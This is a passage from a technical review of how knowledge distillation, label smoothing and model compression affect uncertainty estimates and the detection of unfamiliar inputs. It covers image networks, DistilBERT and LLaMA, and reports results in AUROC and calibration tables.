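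Vadera and colleagues covered part of each handwritten digit and trained the CIFAR-10 teacher on fewer images, which made the teachers less certain. The table gives AUROC using the entropy of the prediction as the score. Each row includes two students, one with the teacher's design and one that is wider.

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Teacher | Same-size student | Wider student |
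|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Printed letters | 0.944 | 0.736 | 0.670 |
| Convolutional, digits | Printed letters | 0.888 | 0.841 | 0.882 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.729 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.790 | 0.760 | 0.779 |

The loss from distillation was very large for the fully connected network, and extra width made it larger. For the convolutional networks, the wider students almost matched or beat their teachers. A larger student can still be worthwhile because it replaces thousands of networks.

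These students were trained on the prediction of one ensemble member at a time. When Vadera and colleagues instead used a running average of the members' predictions, the fully connected student of the same size improved to 0.782 and the wider one to 0.751. Noisy targets may therefore explain part of what the fully connected network lost in distillation.

Each student also had an extra output that predicted the average entropy of the members' predictions. Subtracting this from the entropy of the student's own prediction gives its estimate of knowledge uncertainty. On printed letters, knowledge uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.990 for the fully connected teacher, but only 0.803 for its same-size student. The study didn't test detection with a network trained without a teacher, so it is unknown how much of each drop in performance is due to distillation.

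### Students that predict the spread

Malinin and colleagues wanted a single student that could also reproduce the members' disagreement. Their method, ensemble distribution distillation, trains the student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible set of class probabilities. The student learns to make the members' individual predictions likely under this distribution, instead of matching only their average.

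A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter αₖ for each class, which the student calculates as exp(zₖ) from its logit zₖ. The average predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, which is the ordinary softmax. The sum determines how closely the predictions cluster around that average.

| Logits | Parameters | Average | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
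| (3.91, 3.91) | (50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 |
| (−3.00, −3.00) | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 |

The student can therefore represent both of the earlier cat-and-dog photographs. With both parameters at 50, nearly all the likely predictions are close to (0.5, 0.5), while with both at 0.05, most are close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). MSP is 0.5 in both cases because they differ only in the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the parameters, so in this kind of student a low energy score predicts that the ensemble members would disagree.

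For the CIFAR-100 networks tested on scenes, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Network | Entropy | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.756 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.824 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary student | 0.738 | – |
| Dirichlet student | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| Dirichlet student with extra images | 0.836 | 0.865 |

Replacing this ensemble's best score, knowledge uncertainty, with the ordinary student's entropy lowers AUROC by 0.146, from 0.884 to 0.738. Of this drop, 0.060 is the advantage knowledge uncertainty had over entropy in the ensemble. A network with a single softmax output cannot calculate knowledge uncertainty, but an engineer already using entropy or MSP would not have had this advantage. The other 0.086 is the drop in entropy's AUROC between the ensemble and the ordinary student. Entropy depends only on the average prediction, and the Dirichlet student's average prediction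 avoided most of this second drop. A single network of this size could therefore have kept more of the ensemble's performance than the ordinary student did.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all of the loss was avoidable. The ensemble's AUROC on scenes was 0.945 with entropy and 0.944 with knowledge uncertainty, so measuring disagreement did not improve on entropy. The ordinary student had an AUROC of 0.890, and the Dirichlet student reached 0.915 with entropy, or 0.944 with extra images.

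Extra training data also helped in a simpler experiment. Malinin and colleagues trained 100 small networks on points arranged in three spirals, then distilled them into a Dirichlet student. In some areas far from the spirals, the student predicted little disagreement among the networks. Adding a ring of distant points to the student's training data, with the ensemble's predictions for them, corrected this.

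Even a successful Dirichlet student doesn't copy its ensemble exactly. Malinin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student was more uncertain than its ensemble on unfamiliar images, probably because the members' predictions formed patterns that a Dirichlet distribution can't represent, such as several separate clusters. This didn't seem to harm detection, since the student was still less uncertain on familiar images.

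### When the members are too confident

Training a Dirichlet student is difficult when the members put almost all their probability on one class. Their predictions then lie in the corners of the probability space, while an untrained student's Dirichlet distribution is centred near the middle. Malinin and colleagues had to start training at a temperature of 10 and gradually lower it to 1.

This approach fails for some networks. Fathullah and Gales couldn't use it on their DenseNets, which were so confident on the training images that training became unstable. They also note that copying disagreement is pointless when the ensemble's members hardly disagree. The members of Abbasi's traffic ensemble also disagreed little, and the student trained to reproduce their spread was the worst detector in the study when using the energy score.

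*Self-Distribution Distillation* does not need a separate ensemble. During training, random noise added before the last layer makes one network produce several different predictions. The same network learns to output, without the noise, a Dirichlet distribution that describes these predictions. With MSP, these networks had an average AUROC of 0.784 on scenes and 0.830 on house numbers, compared with 0.773 and 0.797 for ordinary networks, though the results varied between runs.

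Fathullah and Gales then distilled an ensemble of five such networks into one Dirichlet student. The student's MSP was worse than the ensemble's at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.803 compared with 0.824 on scenes, and 0.846 compared with 0.865 on house numbers. When knowledge uncertainty was used instead, the student's AUROC was higher than the ensemble's by 0.029 on scenes and 0.025 on house numbers.

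*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) applies the Dirichlet method to ten ResNet-50 networks trained on the full ImageNet. It approximates the members' predictions with a Dirichlet distribution and trains the student to match that distribution. The student closely matched the ensemble's detection on three of four test sets, all of which contain difficult, corrupted or restyled images of known classes. It did not closely match the ensemble on ImageNet-O, the only set made up of unfamiliar classes.

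### Simulated members and probability intervals

More recent methods replace the Dirichlet distribution with other ways to represent disagreement. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, argue that distilling each member into a smaller network of its own loses uncertainty too, because smaller networks tend to vary less. Their student learns to simulate new members. For a single output, a simulated member has the form

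f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · Z

where μ(x) is the average output for the input x, Z is a list of random numbers, and Φ(x) determines how much those numbers change the output. One draw of Z defines a complete member, which can then be applied to any input. The student is a single network that calculates μ and Φ, so producing more members costs little. Park and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than earlier ensemble-distillation methods on several benchmarks, and also apply the method to fine-tuned language models.

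Wang and colleagues' method, credal ensemble distillation, trains a student to predict an interval of probabilities for each class, from the lowest probability that any member gives the class to the highest. For the photograph on which both members give (0.5, 0.5), the interval for "cat" is the single value 0.5. For the photograph on which they disagree, it is 0.01 to 0.99. The method measures knowledge uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within the intervals, which is 0 for the first photograph and 0.637 for the second. With more members or classes, this measure generally differs from mutual information.

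The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The ResNet-50 networks were pretrained on other images.

| Network and score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.894 | 0.876 | 0.936 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 0.900 | 0.876 | 0.895 |
| Ordinary student, entropy | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.940 |
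| Dirichlet student, knowledge uncertainty | 0.909 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| Interval student, knowledge uncertainty | 0.936 | 0.887 | 0.967 |

The interval student beat its ensemble on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so it did more than preserve what the ensemble already had. Part of its lead over the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty may come from the different formula, since the ensemble's was calculated as mutual information. On ResNet-18, the differences between the interval student, the ordinary student and the ensemble's entropy were smaller than the variation between runs. The Dirichlet student did badly on ResNet-50 because its training partly failed, and its accuracy averaged 80%, compared with 92% for the ordinary student.

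None of the students kept the ensemble's calibration. With VGG-16, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.5%, while the ordinary student's was 6.9%, slightly worse than a single network's 6.4%. The ordinary student still kept most of the ensemble's gain in detection.

Wang and colleagues haven't yet applied the interval method to tasks with 100 or more classes. With so many classes, most of the members' probabilities are close to zero, which could make it hard for the student to learn the intervals' widths.

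## Why can soft targets make confidence a worse guide?

Soft targets can reduce a network's confidence in its right answers more than in its wrong ones, which makes maximum softmax probability (MSP) less useful for telling them apart. Label smoothing has this effect, which can be explained by its gradients. Distillation changes the gradients differently because a teacher's confidence varies between training inputs. Abbasi still found that distillation at a temperature of 4 harmed detection. None of the five explanations in the table accounts for all of the evidence.

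| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the top logit | Right answers lose the most confidence | Holds for label smoothing, but probably not for distillation at T = 4 |
| Lost capacity or accuracy | Smaller and less accurate students lose the most | Size matters, but accuracy explains little |
| Inherited blind spots | A student misses what its teacher misses | Fits some energy-score results, but not MSP |
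| Information left in the hidden layer | Feature-space detectors keep what MSP loses | Fits the traffic results; mixed on images |
| Transferred over-confidence | An over-confident teacher makes its student over-confident and worse at detection | Students often become over-confident, but not necessarily worse at detection |

### Suppression of the top logit

Label smoothing of strength a over K classes sets the target at 1 − a + a/K for the correct class and a/K for every other class. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits moves each logit by its target minus the network's current probability for that class. The current probability is the same whichever target is in use, so smoothing changes the step only by the change in the target:

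correct class: (1 − a + a/K) − 1 = −a(1 − 1/K)

any wrong class: a/K − 0 = +a/K

Compared with ordinary training, smoothing pushes the top logit down by a(1 − 1/K) when the network's prediction is right, because that logit belongs to the correct class, and up by a/K when the prediction is wrong. With a = 0.1 and K = 1,000 classes, the two pushes are 0.0999 down and 0.0001 up.

The upward push is tiny, but MSP depends on the differences between logits. If the model's top class is correct, its lead over every other class shrinks by 0.1, whereas if the top class is wrong, its lead over the correct class grows by 0.1 and its lead over the other wrong classes stays the same.

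Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) derived these gradients in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* to explain why a smoothed network's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. Their main version also covers ambiguous inputs: if a prediction has a true probability c of being right, smoothing pushes its top logit down by a(c − 1/K) on average. So when two predictions have the same MSP, smoothing lowers confidence more for the one that is more likely to be right.

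Smoothing does harm on inputs that the network fits badly, where it can be confident and wrong. If the network fitted its targets perfectly, smoothing would do no harm, because it would keep confidences in the same order. For example, true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would become about 0.81 and 0.54.

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street photographs. They changed only the smoothing strength and left out MixUp and CutMix, which also alter the labels. Smoothing made MSP worse at separating right from wrong answers on all three networks, and stronger smoothing did more damage, even where it improved accuracy. When only 1% of accepted ImageNet answers were allowed to be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost no photographs. In one street scene, a smoothed network and an ordinary one both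 labelled part of the pavement as road, but the ordinary one did so with much lower confidence.

Xia and colleagues also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 9,088 pictures with the highest MSPs, a tenth of the total.

| Smoothing strength | ResNet-50: sketches accepted | ResNet-50: wrong answers accepted | Transformer: sketches accepted | Transformer: wrong answers accepted |
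|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 168 | 559 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 470 | 859 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 774 | 1,161 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 905 | 1,470 | 548 |

The sketches are the study's closest match to unfamiliar inputs, since they show known classes in a style the networks had not seen. Xia and colleagues did not test unfamiliar classes, but suggest doing so in future work. The result might not fully carry over to those classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity. For example, a photograph of several ImageNet objects is familiar but can have a low MSP because several labels fit it.

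Direct tests also found that label smoothing makes MSP worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It lowered MSP's AUROC on Abbasi's traffic, and Lee and Cheon found lower AUROC on images at every smoothing strength. Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give unfamiliar images equal probabilities for every class. Smoothing adds the same term to the loss but applies it to familiar images. It is also equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every familiar image equal probabilities for every class.

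The smoothed networks' logits still contained information about errors. Among answers with the same MSP, Xia and colleagues found that the wrong ones tended to have higher top logits than the right ones. In ordinarily trained networks there was little difference. A method called logit normalisation uses this information by dividing the top logit by the overall size of the logits:

score = maxₖ vₖ / (Σⱼ |vⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

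Here v is the logits minus their mean, and p is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on validation data. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one input logits of 10 and 8 for its top two classes and another input 12 and 10, with all other logits 0. The MSPs are 0.85 and 0.88, so the second input ranks higher. With p = 5, the normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.935, so the second input ranks lower. Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones at rejecting errors, but made little difference to the ordinary networks.

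### A teacher in place of the uniform target

Distillation at T = 1 replaces the uniform part of the target with the teacher's probabilities. A teacher term with weight a adds a push of a(tₖ − yₖ) to each logit, where tₖ is the teacher's probability for class k and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the student's top class is correct, the term therefore pushes that class's logit down by a(1 − tₖ), so the push is larger when the teacher gives the class a lower probability.

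The earlier teacher, which classified photographs as cat, dog or horse, gave "cat" a probability of 0.997 on the clear photograph and 0.88 on the less clear one. The table shows the extra push on the student's top logit.

| Training | Student rightly answers "cat" | Student wrongly answers "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, a = 0.1, either photograph | −0.067 | +0.033 |
| Distillation, a = 0.9, clear photograph | −0.002 | +0.002 |
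| Distillation, a = 0.9, less clear photograph | −0.11 | +0.11 |

Label smoothing lowers confidence in a right answer by the same amount on both photographs. Distillation barely lowers it for the clear photograph but lowers it more for the less clear one, which helps rank them correctly. Distillation can also reinforce a wrong answer, but only to the extent that the teacher gives that answer probability.

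Distillation at T = 1 should therefore do less harm than label smoothing, and Abbasi's results are consistent with this. The student distilled from the ensemble at T = 1 had almost the same MSP AUROC as the directly trained student, while label smoothing lowered the AUROC by 0.008. But this is a weak test, because the teacher's targets at T = 1 were nearly the same as the ordinary labels.

At higher temperatures the argument no longer works in this simple form, because distillation softens the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's. With the usual factor of T², the extra push on a logit is

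a · (sₖ(1) − yₖ) + a · T · (tₖ(T) − sₖ(T))

where sₖ is the student's probability at the temperature in brackets. At T = 1, the student's probabilities cancel and leave a(tₖ − yₖ). At any other temperature, the push depends on the student's current logits as well as on the targets.

Training at T = 4 moves the gaps between the student's logits towards the teacher's, so it can raise the student's confidence as well as lower it. For the clear photograph, the teacher's logits are (10, 4, 0), and its probability for "cat" at T = 4 is 0.77, which looks like heavy label smoothing. If the student's logits are (6, 4, 0), its own probability at T = 4 is only 0.55, and with a = 0.9 the extra push on "cat" is 0.68 upwards. If the student's logits are (14, 4, 0), the push is 0.48 downwards.

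The comparison with smoothing is more accurate when only the teacher's probabilities are softened. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, kept the student at T = 1 in their main distillation experiments. A student trained this way that matched a target of 0.77 would have an MSP of 0.77 in use.

Abbasi softened both networks, and the student distilled at T = 4 was more confident than the directly trained one, with twice as many of its MSPs rounding to exactly 1. If distillation had generally suppressed the top logit, such scores would have been rarer. The gradients also describe only the training inputs, so they can't show how confident a student will be about a class that neither network has seen.

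### Lost capacity or accuracy

A small student may lack the capacity to learn both the right answers and the rest of the teacher's distribution. If this is why confidence becomes a worse guide, the effect should be larger in smaller students, and they should also become less accurate.

Abbasi's smallest student networks lost the most from distillation at T = 4, but size had little effect on MSP without a teacher. Cutting the directly trained student to a third of its width lowered MSP's AUROC by 0.008, which could be due to chance, and doubling the width lowered it by 0.003. With the energy score, however, the narrow network's AUROC fell by 0.024. These comparisons cover only one of the three training periods, and the MSP figures use the rounded scores.

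Lower accuracy explains even less: by the earlier estimate, about 0.004 of the 0.020 that the T = 4 student lost with MSP. Accuracy can also rise while detection gets worse. Smoothing sometimes made Xia and colleagues' networks more accurate but their confidence less useful. The CIFAR-10 student distilled from 100 networks was likewise more accurate than a single network but worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

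When a large, accurate teacher produces a poor student, researchers have often blamed a mismatch in ability. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, argue that the teacher may instead be too over-confident for the student to imitate. After they calibrated the teachers, larger ones produced better students.

A narrower version of the capacity explanation fits Abbasi's results better. At T = 4, a student too small to match every logit may make larger errors in the gap between its top two classes, which largely determines MSP. This would explain why smaller students lost more, and why a student trained on only the teacher's top label avoided most of the harm. Abbasi did not measure these errors, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

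### Inherited blind spots

Lee and Cheon's experiments with outlier exposure showed that students can learn from a teacher to detect unfamiliar inputs. Students might learn a teacher's weaknesses in the same way. If so, a student should miss the inputs its teacher misses, and share more of these failures the more closely it follows the teacher.

Abbasi's main evidence for inheritance is that, with the energy score, both teachers and the student distilled from the ensemble at T = 4 were worse than the directly trained student at detecting near unknowns. Abbasi notes that the distilled student's AUROC, 0.788, matches the wide teacher's to three decimal places. The match is probably a coincidence, because this student learned from the ensemble, not the wide teacher. The ensemble scored 0.805, so the student did worse than it would have by copying its teacher exactly.

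At T = 4, distillation from the wide teacher also moved the student's ranking of flows towards its teacher's more than three times as far as distillation from the ensemble did. The two teachers' AUROCs with MSP differed by 0.017, but their students' differed by only 0.002. If inheritance caused most of the harm, the students should have differed more.

To judge how large these shifts are, Abbasi measured how much the directly trained student's rank correlation differed from one ensemble member to another, none of which had taught it. The median difference was 0.006, and 95% of the differences were below 0.016. The shift of 0.007 for the ensemble's student is about what one would expect between two arbitrary teachers. Abbasi warns that the comparison is rough, because calculating the shift already subtracts the directly trained student's preference.

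The largest shift, 0.043, was in a student distilled from a transformer. It detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the directly trained student with the energy score, but worse with MSP. Following a teacher more closely therefore doesn't reliably make detection worse, and the effect can depend on the score.

### Information left in the hidden layer

MSP is computed from the logits, so it loses any information that the last layer discards. Suppose the hidden layer represents one input as (3, 0) and another as (3, 8), and the last layer uses only the first number. The two inputs then have identical logits, and therefore the same MSP, although they are far apart in the hidden layer.

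Yang et al. prove a general form of this result. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar features in the directions that the last layer uses, and the layer responds only weakly to the other directions, the two groups must have nearly the same distributions of MSPs and of energy scores. A feature-space detector can still separate the two groups.

Müller and colleagues showed how label smoothing changes the features in a network's hidden layer. If the classes' weight vectors have about the same length, a class's logit is higher when an input's features lie closer to that class's vector. Smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, so it encourages each training image's features to lie close to the correct class's vector and equally far from all the others.

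To show this, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected images' features onto the plane through those classes' weight vectors. Without smoothing, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy changed little, going from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet.

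In one ImageNet example, the classes were toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench (a fish). Without smoothing, the network's representations of poodle photographs varied in how much they resembled those of tench. Smoothing almost erased this variation. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image the network was given. With smoothing, this amount fell during training until the difference revealed little more than the image's class.

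Losing this information makes a network a worse teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had one of 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. Later studies disagreed about whether smoothed teachers are always worse. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but found that smoothing also moved similar classes further apart.

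*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attributes part of the disagreement to temperature. When the teacher had been trained with label smoothing, distillation at higher temperatures spread the student's features towards similar classes. This might make unfamiliar inputs that resemble known classes harder to detect, but it can't explain Abbasi's results, because those teachers were trained on ordinary labels.

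Tight clusters make unfamiliar inputs easier for a feature-space detector to find if those inputs fall between the clusters, but the detector will miss any that end up inside them. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues for the first outcome and reports that smoothing improves nearest-neighbour detection. Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 plots make this plausible, since a cluster that was tight for training images spread towards the centre for new ones.

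Abbasi's results fit this explanation. Both label smoothing and distillation at T = 4 made MSP worse but feature-space detection better. The student trained to reproduce the disagreement among the ensemble's members did badly with the energy score but was one of the best detectors with feature-space scores. Its AUROC was higher than that of the student distilled at T = 1, by 0.077 with the Mahalanobis distance and by 0.043 with nearest neighbours. Abbasi suggests that training on disagreement distorted the overall size of the logits, which the energy score depends on, but left the features intact.

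The same pattern does not always appear on images, where distillation greatly improved nearest-neighbour detection on a ResNet-50 but worsened it on a large DeiT. Finding the information in the hidden layer also does not explain why it fails to reach the outputs. One possible cause is the student's errors in matching its teacher's logits.

### Transferred over-confidence

An over-confident teacher gives soft targets that are too close to ordinary labels. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, describe such a teacher's output as a mixture of well-calibrated probabilities and the label. If the label's share is k, a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's term gives the calibrated probabilities a weight of 0.9(1 − k), which is 0.45 when k = 0.5.

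Kim and colleagues distilled 17 teachers into two small networks on CIFAR-100. The teachers' calibration errors accounted for 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's. The teachers' own accuracies accounted for 68% and 56%. The teachers differed in design, so something else about their designs could explain these correlations.

They therefore also changed the confidence of individual teachers by dividing the teachers' logits by an extra factor of 1.5 before distillation. The table shows how much of each network's calibration error came from over-confidence, in percentage points.

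| Teacher and student | Teacher before → after | Student before → after | Student accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 → 1.2 | 16.9 → 8.5 | 72.7% → 73.7% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 11.2 → 2.4 | 11.1 → 2.9 | 75.3% → 75.9% |

Reducing the teacher's over-confidence made the students less over-confident. But in the first pair, the student improved even though the teacher's calibration error across all classes rose from 0.081 to 0.131. Softer targets may therefore matter more than good calibration.

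In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four teachers into a small MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, with and without MixUp. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean over-confidence.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student | Student trained with MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
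| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 |

The students rank in the same order as their teachers, and the only under-confident students came from the clearly under-confident teacher. The students of the two best teachers were about 9 points less accurate than their teachers when trained without MixUp, which may explain why they were more over-confident. A student that copies the confidence of a better network will be too confident for its own accuracy.

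The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Two teachers were over-confident by 4.2 and 4.4 points, but their students, both trained with MixUp, by 2.1 and 6.2. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) also shows that a student need not copy a teacher's poor calibration if its training includes methods such as MixUp and CutMix.

Language models can also pass over-confidence on to their students. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered 44.7% of multiple-choice algebra problems correctly with an average confidence of 74.5%. Its student was also over-confident, with an accuracy of 26.6% and a confidence of 48%. A small classifier that read the teacher's hidden layers was much better calibrated, with an accuracy of 50.3% and a confidence of 52%. A student trained on that classifier's probabilities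 answered 29.4% correctly with a confidence of 35.5%. The teacher's hidden layers therefore contained a better estimate of its uncertainty than its outputs did.

None of these calibration studies measured the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and a change in calibration may barely affect it. If a student exactly matched Kim and colleagues' corrected targets, the gaps between its logits would be the teacher's gaps divided by 1.5, so its MSPs would equal the original teacher's after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank, but it raised MSP's AUROC by only 0.001 on Abbasi's directly trained student.

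Abbasi's planted-shortcut experiment is also evidence against over-confidence being a general cause of poor detection. Students of the over-confident teachers became more over-confident but detected unknown services better with the energy score.

Better probabilities on familiar inputs don't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar ones. Abbasi applied temperature scaling to each network, then measured the average negative log probability it gave the correct service, where lower is better. The label-smoothed student scored 0.561 and the student distilled from the ensemble at T = 4 scored 0.565, both better than the directly trained student's 0.609. But both were worse at detecting unknown services with MSP.

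## Do language models and pruned or quantised networks behave the same way?

DistilBERT, a widely used distilled text model, is worse than its teacher at detecting unfamiliar text using maximum softmax probability (MSP). Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a large language model and a smaller student. Pruning removes some of a network's weights, and quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits. Mild pruning or quantisation usually does little harm to detection on images, but there is much less evidence for language models. Many studies of compression measure only accuracy.

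### DistilBERT and its teacher

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained text classifiers to judge whether film reviews were favourable, then used MSP to separate the reviews from other English texts. The classifiers included BERT, a transformer first trained on a large body of general text, and DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from it. The table gives AUROC.

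| Unfamiliar text | BERT Base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Multi30K (translation) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| WMT16 (translation) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| RTE (reasoning) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SNLI (reasoning) | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.881 | 0.831 |

DistilBERT was worse than BERT on all five sets. With a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar texts, it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the film reviews, compared with 33.0% for BERT. It still did much better than older networks without general pretraining, whose average AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.73.

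Hendrycks and colleagues warn that distillation can be harmful, based on accuracy rather than the detection results. When they trained models to answer questions about CNN articles and tested them on *Daily Mail* articles, DistilBERT's score fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, while BERT's fell from 53.2% to 46.7%. On restaurant reviews, by contrast, a DistilBERT trained on American restaurants was slightly more accurate on Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones.

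The detection results compare a student with its teacher, but not with a directly trained model of the student's size. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and BERT Base has 109 million, so the drop of 0.050 may come from size alone. A much larger version of BERT reached 0.884, barely better than BERT Base, but that doesn't show how models smaller than BERT Base perform.

DistilBERT is also distilled at an earlier stage than the image students, during general pretraining. It then learns to classify reviews from ordinary labels, without a teacher's soft targets for "favourable" and "unfavourable". The result therefore concerns a classifier built on a distilled model rather than one that was itself distilled.

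### Accuracy on shifted text

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) included the same-size controls that the detection test lacks, but measured only accuracy. In one task, models decided whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned from ordinary sentence pairs, and the shifted test, HANS, consists of artificial pairs designed so that shortcuts such as counting shared words fail.

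| Model | Parameters | Ordinary pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM, also distilled | 66 million | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% |

Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself plays a significant role, because the distilled models' average relative loss across three tasks was slightly larger than the two controls'. But on HANS the controls did almost as badly as the distilled models, so their small size probably explains most of the loss. All four small models also scored close to chance, which leaves little room for differences between them.

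A model can be inaccurate on shifted text and still detect it. For example, a model that performs at chance on HANS could still have a low MSP on those pairs, so a threshold would flag them. However, Du and colleagues found that compressed models tend to be over-confident on easy examples that a shortcut can solve. If unfamiliar text contains the same shortcuts, its MSP might also be too high, but they did not test this.

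Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, also define robustness as accuracy on shifted data. They found a wider gap between teacher and student on shifted data than on familiar data. Their remedy gives more weight to training examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same when the text is paraphrased. It improved average performance on shifted data over ordinary distillation by 4.34 percentage points for sentence reasoning and 14.94 for question answering. They did not measure whether the student's confidence could be used to identify the shifted texts.

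### How a language model gets a softmax score

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can use the model as a classifier by asking it to choose from a list of options and comparing the logits of the tokens that stand for them.

Suppose the options are "positive" and "negative", and their logits are 5 and 3. Softmax over these two tokens alone gives an MSP of 0.88. If the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 1,000, the probability of "positive" over the whole vocabulary is only 0.13. On a second input, the two logits are 8 and 6, and the other tokens' logits are unchanged. The MSP over the two options is still 0.88, but the probability of "positive" over the whole vocabulary is 0.68. Restricting softmax to the options therefore discards information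 about how likely the model was to give any of the listed answers.

Class names often consist of several tokens. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use only the first token of each name, and rename a class if its first token is the same as another's. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for the smallest model, before and after fine-tuning on the familiar classes. The last column gives results for an angle-based feature-space detector.

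| Familiar text | MSP, before | MSP, after | Angle, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.441 | 0.959 | 0.993 |
| Banking requests | 0.720 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Travel requests | 0.584 | 0.942 | 0.978 |

For banking and travel, the unfamiliar texts are other kinds of requests from the same field, so they are near OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results before fine-tuning to the model's difficulty producing the class names. If so, MSP partly measures whether the model can follow the answer format.

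Smaller language models were not always worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs with MSP. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC on travel requests rose from 0.584 for the smallest model to 0.739 for the largest, but on film reviews it fell from 0.905 to 0.776. A small student of a large language model would therefore not necessarily start with the disadvantage that small image networks usually have.

Free text is harder to score because there is no fixed list of answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score lower. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59. A common correction takes the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.9 here. But even when a model puts all its probability on one answer, it may split that probability between wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". The correction does not add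 the two together, so a low score can reflect uncertainty about the wording.

### A student that detected unfamiliar text better than its teacher

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a teacher that runs Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, several times per question. It uses 10 to 20 differently worded prompts and takes a weighted average of the predictions. The student is also a Mistral 7B, so it is no smaller, but it runs only once per question, which made it 11 to 36 times faster.

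The researchers trained two students to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, one with an ordinary softmax output and one that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The table gives AUROC for separating Amazon reviews from other texts, using the entropy of the average prediction.

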